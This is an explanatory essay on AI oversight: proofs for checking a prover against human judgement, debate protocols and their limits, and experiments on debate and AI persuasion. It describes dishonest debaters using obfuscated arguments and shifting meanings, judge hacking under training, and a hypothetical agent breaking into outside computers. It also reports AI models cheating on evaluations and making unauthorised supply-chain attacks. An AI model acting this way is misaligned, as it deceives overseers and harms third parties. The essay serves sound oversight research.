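An overseer would often be content to confirm the output of a program that asks a million questions, rather than 2ⁿ, by asking far fewer. In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover method can do this for every computation with an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* explains the intuition. If the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

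For example, a program could send an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the output. If the oracle's answers are random, checking some of them gives the verifier no information about the rest. If exactly one answer is false, a verifier who checks 1,000 of the million has only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Yael Kalai, one of the inventors of the KLVY compiler, and her MIT colleagues Liyan Chen and Zoe Xi looked for computations that avoid this problem. *How to Avoid Debate*, which they published in July 2026, describes two. In one, the output does not depend on a small number of answers. In the other, the oracle itself is a polynomial.

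### Checking a sample of the judgements

Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A 1%-robust program that queries the oracle a million times gives the same output even if someone changes any 10,000 of the answers.

If at most 1% of the prover's reported answers are wrong, the output is still correct. If more than 1% are wrong, a random check finds a wrong answer with probability greater than 1%. The probability that 299 independent checks all miss is then below 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. Getting this below one in a million takes 1,375 checks. Neither number of checks depends on how many questions the program asks, so 299 would also be enough for a billion judgements.

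The calculation assumes that the prover fixes all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give the correct answer to each question that the verifier picks and use false answers everywhere else. The prover therefore has to make a commitment, as in Mahadev's protocol, although here it commits to a list of questions and answers and not to qubits. The cryptographic version has four steps:

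1. The prover runs the whole program and records every question and answer. It combines the entries in pairs with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one is left. It sends this last fingerprint to the verifier.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a record with this fingerprint. The proof also establishes that the program, given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and outputs "yes".
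3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals each one along with the fingerprints that connect it to the last one, about 20 for a record with a million entries.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches the record.

To change an entry after step 1, the prover would need to find two texts with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for a good hash function. Chen, Kalai and Xi use 2/ε checks, or 200 for a 1%-robust program, which would have about a 13% chance of missing. They prove that a false claim has at most a 1/2 chance of passing a single run, so the verifier has to repeat the protocol to be more certain.

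They also give versions that hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, and one for polynomial oracles. The table compares all four. In it, n is the length of the program's input, D is the length of its longest chain of steps, and ℓ is the number of questions. The questions come in d levels, where each level can depend on the answers to earlier ones. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2^σ. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors, as well as factors for question length and cryptographic strength.

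| Computation | Soundness holds against | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions that do not depend on earlier answers | Every prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with questions that may depend on earlier answers | Every prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with questions that may depend on earlier answers | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1/ε | A constant number | 1/ε + n |
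| Any, with an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Provers that cannot break the cryptography | 1 | log n | n |

For human oversight, the number of questions to the oracle probably matters most, since a person's time costs far more than a computer's. Cryptography does little to reduce that number when the questions do not depend on each other. It mainly reduces the number of rounds and the amount of data the verifier's computer has to process.

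### When one question depends on another

Spot-checking shows whether the recorded answers are right, but not whether the program would have asked those questions. Suppose a program asks an accountant which of 1,000 invoices look suspicious, then asks detailed questions about the suspicious ones. A dishonest prover could replace a few of the suspicious invoices with harmless ones and report the accountant's true answers about those. Every detailed answer the verifier checked would be correct.

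If no question depends on an earlier answer, the program can work out its questions from the input without consulting the oracle, so the verifier can easily use an existing doubly efficient proof to confirm that they are the right ones. But a later question may depend on all 1,000 earlier answers, and the verifier is supposed to avoid checking them all.

The definition of robustness also has to account for such knock-on effects. When someone changes an answer, the program bases its next questions on the changed answer, and the oracle answers those questions correctly. Only the changed answers count towards the limit of ε, however many later questions they affect. If one early answer determines which half of the program runs, and the two halves can give different outputs, the program is not robust for any useful ε.

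The cryptographic version handles dependent questions in step 2, where the prover shows that every recorded question follows from the recorded answers. A prover with unlimited power could find a second record with the same fingerprint, so the versions without cryptography need another way to handle these questions.

They use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and rejects records that are far from any valid one. A dishonest prover still has some freedom, because many sets of early answers differ only slightly from the true one and may lead to different later questions. The prover could choose among these sets after seeing which entries the verifier asks to read.

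Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this by having the prover send a checksum for each level of questions at the start. A simple checksum adds up the positions of the "yes" answers. If the true answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, the checksum is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing one answer gives 7, 10, 5, 4 or 13, depending on which one, so each record with at most one change has its own checksum. The real checksums do the same for more changes. No amount of computing power lets the prover find another record close to the true one with the same checksum, because none exists.

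The verifier then works backwards from the output. One proof of proximity reduces checking the claimed output to checking a few entries at each level of questions. Another shows that the entries from the last level contain the right questions, given the earlier answers. The verifier repeats this step for each earlier level until it reaches the first, where the questions depend only on the input and an ordinary proof is enough.

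### When the oracle is a polynomial

The method in the last row of the table works even if the computation is not robust, because the oracle can answer the kind of question the lawyer could not. The prover commits to two polynomials. G encodes the list of questions and F encodes the answers, so G(5) is the fifth question and F(5) is its answer. The prover shows that the program gives the claimed output with these questions and answers.

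The verifier picks a random field element u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle one question, G(u). If every answer is right, the oracle returns F(u). If any answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial an honest prover would have used, and two different polynomials agree at only a limited number of points. With a degree of one million and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most about 3 in 10³³. So one question is enough to check a million answers, however much the output depends on each of them.

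A person cannot serve as this oracle, because G(u) is usually not the code for any real question. Chen, Kalai and Xi have databases in mind, since there is a standard way to extend any database to a polynomial. But one value of that polynomial generally depends on every entry, as in the example with four opinions, so someone the verifier trusts would have to store the database and compute the value correctly. I infer from this that the method would not work with an ordinary web search.

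Chen, Kalai and Xi describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, a case they leave open. If such a model could stand in for a person's judgement, a verifier might be able to ask the model questions that nobody could ask the person.

### Are human judgements robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that changes when a few of their answers change would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They have not tested this, and they leave open how to turn the idea into a theoretical model and which realistic tasks would qualify.

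Their own example of a contract does not obviously qualify. If every passage has to be correct, one harmful clause in a contract of 1,000 passages changes the verdict. That verdict depends on 0.1% of the answers but is still meaningful, since one bad clause can ruin a client.

Asking more people about each passage does not solve this problem. With 11 lawyers for each of 1,000 passages, there are 11,000 answers, and changing six of them, about 0.05%, reverses the majority on one passage. With 101 lawyers per passage, it takes 51 changes out of 101,000 answers, which is about the same share. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of six false answers among 11,000, the overseer would need several thousand random checks, which is more work than asking one lawyer about each passage. This calculation is an inference from the definition of robustness, and it does not rule out a cleverer kind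 of redundancy.

This method is better suited to tasks that depend on an overall total. If a program asks a million people whether they approve of a proposal and 550,000 say yes, a cheating prover would have to change at least 50,000 answers, or 5%, to remove the majority. But the definition requires robustness for every input, and in a vote of 500,001 to 499,999, changing one answer would remove the majority. The program would therefore have to be restricted to votes that are not close.

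An honest AI could also fail these checks. In the theorems, the prover asks the oracle every question itself. In practice, the protocol is only needed because the lawyer can't answer every question, so the AI would have to predict the lawyer's answers. If its predictions were right 99.5% of the time, they would be accurate enough for a 1%-robust program to give the right output. But the verifier rejects after any mismatch, and with 299 checks the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 78%. Noise caused the same problem in the early trap protocols, until Leichtle and colleagues allowed a limited share of tests to fail. A similar allowance might work here, but the published proofs do not include one.

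These proofs don't catch systematic errors in human judgement, because the theorems treat the oracle's answer as correct by definition. An answer in the prover's record counts as wrong only if it differs from what the person would have said, whether or not the person is right. If lawyers regularly overlook a certain kind of clause, an honest prover will report that they see nothing wrong with it, and every spot-check will confirm the report.

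Taking a majority helps only if people make their mistakes independently. If each of five people is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same 10% of questions, so is the majority, and adding more people who make the same mistakes would not help. An AI that wrote the contract could also put harmful clauses where lawyers are least likely to notice them. People's error rate would then depend on the AI, and measuring their usual error rate would not reveal it.

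The method also requires someone to write the program that decides which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. For a contract this is fairly easy, but nobody has such a program for deciding whether a scientific theory is promising or a plan will succeed. Chen, Kalai and Xi list this case as an open problem. Treating the person as an oracle removes the need to define good judgement, but the overseer still has to specify how to combine individual judgements into an answer.

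When the answer depends on a single judgement, a random sample will probably miss it. A second AI trying to expose the first could point directly to that judgement, which is how debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relative to any oracle.

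## Can two competing AIs stand in for a missing specification?

Suppose an AI claims that a lawyer would approve all billion versions of a contract. If only one version is bad, asking the lawyer about random versions will probably miss it. But if a second AI can identify the bad version, the lawyer has to judge only that one. Debate rewards the second AI for pointing it out, because it wins if the judge rejects the first AI's claim.

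### How a debate works

Under the debate rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

Suppose someone asks two AI debaters where to go on holiday. Alice, who goes first, recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because the debate follows one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones. If both debaters always make their strongest point, this one line is evidence about the whole tree.

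The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings but not others.

### Why debate can decide everything in PSPACE

Suppose Alice claims that some wording of a clause would protect a client in every circumstance. With 2³⁰ possible wordings and 2³⁰ possible circumstances, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs to consider. In symbols, the claim is

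∃x ∀y: O(x, y) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and O(x, y) is 1 if the lawyer thinks that wording x protects the client in circumstance y. Alice names a wording, Bob names a circumstance, and the lawyer judges that single pair. If a safe wording exists, Alice can name it and win whatever Bob says. If none exists, every wording fails somewhere, and Bob can win by naming the circumstance where Alice's wording fails.

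The same method works for longer claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every". Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the claim is true, Alice can always keep the rest of it true, whatever Bob chooses. When no choices remain, the judge evaluates one concrete case and finds it true. If the claim is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way.

Every problem in PSPACE can take this form. Take a computation of 2ᵏ steps, and let its state be everything in the computer's memory at one moment. The computation leads from state a to state b if there is a middle state m such that the first half of the steps leads from a to m and the second half leads from m to b. Halving k times leaves a claim about a single step. A computation with a polynomial amount of memory takes at most exponentially many steps before it stops or repeats itself, so k is at most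 polynomial and the debate is short.

Debate also cannot go beyond PSPACE if the judge is an efficient algorithm, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every possible debate, one at a time, reusing the same memory. The two classes are therefore equal, which Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE.

This proof still works when the computation consults an oracle. At the end, the judge only has to check an ordinary program step or the answer to a real question for the oracle, such as whether the lawyer approves of this wording in this circumstance. The proof of IP = PSPACE fails with an oracle because it would require asking the lawyer about a field element.

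### What debate assumes about the debaters

The soundness of quantum verification doesn't depend on what the prover wants, but the judge of a debate relies on one debater to expose the other. If Alice offers an unsafe wording and Bob deliberately names a harmless circumstance, the judge will accept a false claim.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice beats every possible Bob if her claim is true, and that an honest Bob beats every possible Alice if it is false. This covers every strategy the liar could use, but only if the liar faces a capable opponent who really tries to win.

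Developers hope to produce such an opponent by training both debaters to win. If honesty is the best strategy and training finds the best strategies, both debaters will be honest. AlphaZero similarly learned Go by playing against itself, but the rules of Go determine who has won. A person judging a debate can pick the wrong winner, and training then rewards that debater for whatever misled the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on further assumptions about training and deployment to connect success in debate to honesty.

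*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still cause harm by revealing undesirable information through the transcript.

### Narrowing a million steps to one

Irving and colleagues' theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a version in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the task itself, even against a liar with unlimited power.

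Suppose a computation takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and Alice gives a false final result. Bob has run the computation himself and recorded every state.

1. Alice states what the computer's memory contained at the midpoint, step 524,288.
2. Bob compares this with his record. If Alice's state is wrong, he chooses the first half. If it is right, he chooses the second half. Either way, the chosen half starts with a correct state and ends with a false one.
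3. Alice states the midpoint of the chosen half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After 20 rounds, a single step remains. It starts from a correct state and ends in a false one, so the judge can see that the step is wrong.

If Alice had been honest, every step Bob could reach would have been correct, and he would have lost. If the last step requires human judgement, the judge asks a person one question, however long the computation is. The judge's computer still has to read the states that Alice reports, so its work grows with the size of the computation's memory.

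This method can handle a contract in which one harmful clause among 1,000 passages decides the verdict. Bob predicts the lawyer's opinion of every passage and points to the harmful one, and the lawyer reads only that passage. The debaters can make these predictions from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time. The method works only if Bob recognises the clause and reports it.

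Alice can also propose a plan and debate the argument for it. But this requires a complete argument that an honest debater can write out and that people could check step by step if they had enough time.

### When people disagree about the answer

Two careful people may answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extended their method to an oracle that answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes". Their protocol works through the computation as follows:

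1. At each judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes".
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1 together. Each supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as at least one debater chose at random.
3. If the number is no larger than Alice's probability, the computation continues with the answer "yes". Otherwise it continues with "no".
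4. Bob can stop the debate and challenge any of Alice's probabilities. The judge then puts that question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's figure. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a review of studies on caffeine and learning as an example. Alice excludes a study because of a flaw in its method, and predicts that three-quarters of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges this, Alice wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

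The honest debater wins with a probability of at least 60%, which the judge can raise by repeating the debate. The theorem holds only if small changes in people's answers don't add up to a large change in the result. If the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the program outputs "yes" must change by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but not with the length of the computation.

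The constants are far too large for practical use. The published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the challenged question when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, using a slightly different protocol and different constants.

The theorem also covers only random disagreement. If nine out of ten raters overlook a certain kind of flaw, Alice can correctly predict that 10% will notice it, and she will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong about some of the questions.

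### Questioning a copy of the debater

Cross-examination came out of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water need not spill because the total displacement need not increase. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but no increase occurs. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

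Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know which step the opponent will attack later. If every copy gives the same meaning, one of the two steps is false and the opponent can attack it. If different copies give different meanings, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that a set of 2¹⁰⁰ rules, each involving three true-or-false values, has a solution. The solution is too long to write down, but the judge can ask separate copies of Alice for any value in it. Because each copy sees only one question, the copies' answers amount to a fixed table. If no solution exists, the table must break at least one rule. Bob names that rule, and the judge asks three copies of Alice for its three values to check it.

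MIP = NEXP achieves the same with provers who may be working together, but its proof relies on polynomials and fails when the computation involves an oracle. Cross-examination still works with an oracle because the judge only has to check a concrete rule, although Bob now has to find one broken rule among 2¹⁰⁰.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used cross-examination to reduce the judge's work on computations of realistic length. Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge reads only that step.

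Operators can make such copies by resetting a language model, but training the debaters might be harder. Under these rules, a dishonest debater does best when its copies answer consistently with each other but its opponent, which may be another copy of the same model, cannot predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a rock-paper-scissors game between two teams, where all the players are copies of each other and teammates must make the same move without any private signal. They think such a game has no equilibrium, so training may not settle on a stable strategy.

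### Flaws that neither side can find

The OpenAI team tested whether honest experts could reliably win debates before judges who did not know the subject. They used short but difficult physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

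Stricter rules and cross-examination reduced evasion and ambiguity, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, it was possible to build one for every physics question they had been studying, although they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

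In one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, the dishonest debater appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The honest debater was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine. But the honest debater could not say which step was wrong.

Such arguments can be built with simple logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and makes two subclaims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one subclaim is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but nobody knows which. Alice can then defend each subclaim in the same way. After 20 levels, only one of about a million subclaims is false.

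In the bisection example, Bob knew from his record which half to choose. Here he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. If Alice says the number has no factor below X and none above X, Bob knows one of these statements is false. To choose correctly in every round, he would have to factor the number.

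The judge cannot solve this by believing Bob's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who cannot point to an error, and a few checked steps that are all correct. The judge must therefore either accept some false arguments or reject some true ones.

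In the proof of IP = PSPACE, a random check of polynomials exposes the flaw in a false argument, so no one has to find it. Debate uses only questions that a person can answer, but it relies on the opponent's skill to find the flaw. This comparison is an inference from the two proofs.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob does not have to locate the error. Alice is now the prover, and Bob is the estimator:

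1. Alice states her answer to the main question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for their possible answers.
3. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probabilities into a set of answers, and a fixed rule works out what they imply about the main claim. If this does not fit Bob's earlier probability, Alice can earn points by having said correctly whether that probability was too high or too low.
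4. Alice chooses the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates, and Alice earns points if she has correctly said which way Bob is wrong.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice gains very little because she can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong.

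Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for every Alice, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power whose probabilities, on average over the questions, she cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all possible answers and adjusts them whenever Alice could detect a consistent difference from the truth. Each adjustment reduces that difference, and only a limited number are needed.

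Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any theory of scalable oversight. The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

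### Arguments that depend on every detail

Bob's uncertainty can also defeat a true argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of which are correct. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimate for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but together his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

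An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is not too sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the breakdown of a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. But if a conclusion depends on a majority of studies, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4.

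If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This makes the protocol less useful but does not let her win with a false claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

### An opponent that only has to sample

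*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers all of them. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities based on this calculation, and the debate continues on it.

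Suppose Alice claims that 66 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact a majority do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so one picked at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of being false. If Alice defends each paper with a similar breakdown, over five levels in all, a run that makes one random pick at each level has about a one in 880 chance of catching her. About 2,600 runs would give a 95% chance of catching her. Each run ends with one human judgement, while the complete tree contains 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion.

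For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their total as small as possible, and this minimum is ρ. If he picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ.

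This guarantee holds for every false claim and every strategy Alice could use, but the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best choice whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues note that Bob never has to know which subclaims are false. One can therefore infer from the protocol that an overseer could run Bob's calculation as an ordinary computer program, without an AI opponent whose motives matter. Alice would then be a single prover facing random checks, much like the prover in a quantum protocol.

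As in the single-prover proofs, someone still has to specify how to combine the judgements. Here everyone must agree in advance on a rule, such as "the claim is true if a majority of published papers support it", and people must be able to confirm that the rule fits Alice's breakdown.

### Stability and robustness

Stability is closely related to the robustness that Chen, Kalai and Xi need for their single-prover proofs. If a computation gives the same output whenever at most 1% of its answers are wrong, its ρ is at most 100. Stability is more flexible because Bob can give important subclaims more weight. The conclusion is true in every row of the table, and ρ depends on which answers could overturn it.

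| Argument | Wrong answers it can always tolerate | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies must support the claim, and 66 do | 16 | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support the claim, and 50 do | None | 50 |
| One key assumption must be true, and a majority of 99 studies must support the claim, as 66 do | None | About 5 |
| All 1,000 passages of a contract must be acceptable | None | 1,000 |

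A single wrong answer about the key assumption can overturn the argument that depends on it, so that argument is not robust to any useful percentage of wrong answers. But Bob can spend about a fifth of his checks on the assumption and the rest on the studies. A debate can also reject a close vote when one comes up, whereas Chen, Kalai and Xi require a program to be robust on every input.

The work the debate protocol requires multiplies with each level of subclaims, while the number of human judgements in the cryptographic single-prover protocol does not depend on the number of levels. But the single-prover protocol needs a complete program in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can choose how to break down her claim as she goes. Li and colleagues therefore describe the two frameworks as incomparable.

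They also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible if human judgement is a black box. When even the best breakdown has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, any reliable checker needs roughly ρᵈ questions. This count includes the judgements an honest Bob must work out himself. In the contract example, Bob still has to consider about 1,000 passages, although the lawyer reads only one. An AI can do this easily, but with ten subclaims that must all be true at each of 20 levels, Bob would need about 10²⁰ judgements.

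To do better, theorists would have to use some knowledge of how people judge. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use human judgement the way the proof of IP = PSPACE uses a formula, but they leave open whether a different relaxation could help.

### Does debate help real judges?

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that identified a digit from only a few pixels. When two debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters could only reveal real pixels, so they could not make a false statement about the picture.

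Later experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human experts who had read a story argued before human judges who had not. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained similar results in 2024 with language models as debaters. After debates about a text the judges could not read, language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Debate was better than consultancy when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had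 a text the judge could not see. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed.

In these reading experiments, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was information, much of which a debater can share by quoting the right sentence. A gap in understanding is harder to close, because the judge may have all the evidence and still not follow the argument. The OpenAI physics debates tested this kind of gap, and dishonest debaters often did well in them.

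Results from 2026 are also divided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps judges that are weaker than the models they assess. Its judge gives each debater a separate verdict, and in one debate it found both debaters wrong, with 95% confidence in each verdict. A judge that had to choose a winner would have rewarded one of the two wrong answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no such benefit with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The model's accuracy did not differ detectably between debate and consultancy. Debate helped when the judge's initial answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The main reason to hold a debate is to correct the judge's errors, and a debate cannot do that if it mostly reinforces the judge's first answer.

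The judges' confidence was not a reliable guide either. Average confidence fell by 1.4 to 6.5 percentage points in every condition, even where accuracy improved. Judges that started with a wrong answer, for example, became more accurate after a consultancy, but their average confidence fell from about 83% to 77%. An overseer who used rising confidence as a sign of success would have missed this improvement.

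A judge's verdict can depend on style as well as content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which the style of each statement changed but its evidence, facts and conclusion did not. If the judge's verdict changes in such a test, the wording must be the cause. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate.

Most of these experiments used people or models that already knew how to argue, without training them at length to beat a particular judge. Such training could make debaters better at finding errors, but also better at exploiting the judge. The July 2026 research update *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* reports both effects in the same training. A developer who measured only how often a debater won could not tell the two effects apart.

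Experiments also need questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether the judge was right. They can hide the answer from the judge or use a weak judge, but the results still do not show what will happen when no person can check the answer.

A much stronger debater might mislead people in ways no current debater has found. It could also build obfuscated arguments that an equally strong opponent could not untangle. Barnes and colleagues expected to remain uncertain about debaters with superhuman skill even if the debate rules had withstood every dishonest strategy people could devise.

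## Does a verified answer make the AI safe?

Even if a debate always identified the right answer, the judge would not know how the AI had obtained it. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to split a 250-digit number into two smaller factors. The agent breaks into a university's computers, does the calculation there and returns the correct factors. The company multiplies them together and gets the original number, which proves that the factors are correct but does not reveal the break-in.

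### Checking what an AI does

A quantum prover affects the world only through its messages to the verifier, who uses them to reach a verdict. An AI agent can also edit files, run programs, spend money and contact other computers, and checking its report does not verify these actions.

The company could add limits on side effects to its specification. For example, it could forbid the agent to change any file outside one folder, then compare the disk before and after the agent runs. But this comparison would miss the break-in, because it covers only the company's disk, not the university's computers. To rule out every harmful route, someone would have to list every effect that matters, which is as hard as defining "do what people want".

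AI systems already take such routes in tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on.

An overseer can limit side effects by running the agent on isolated machines, and can judge each action as well as the final answer. UK AISI proposes debating questions such as whether an action is the right next step for the research. It acknowledges that this might still miss actions that look harmless one at a time but add up to harm. Judging actions also requires a human judge again, since no formula defines an acceptable action.

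### A judge that an AI can persuade

The verifier in a quantum protocol is a program that does the same arithmetic however confident or friendly the prover sounds. People get tired, make systematic errors and respond to persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

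In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

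| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

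During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone. On the same basis, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

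In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among the people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. This doesn't help an overseer much, because they usually have to decide soon after reading the AI's argument.

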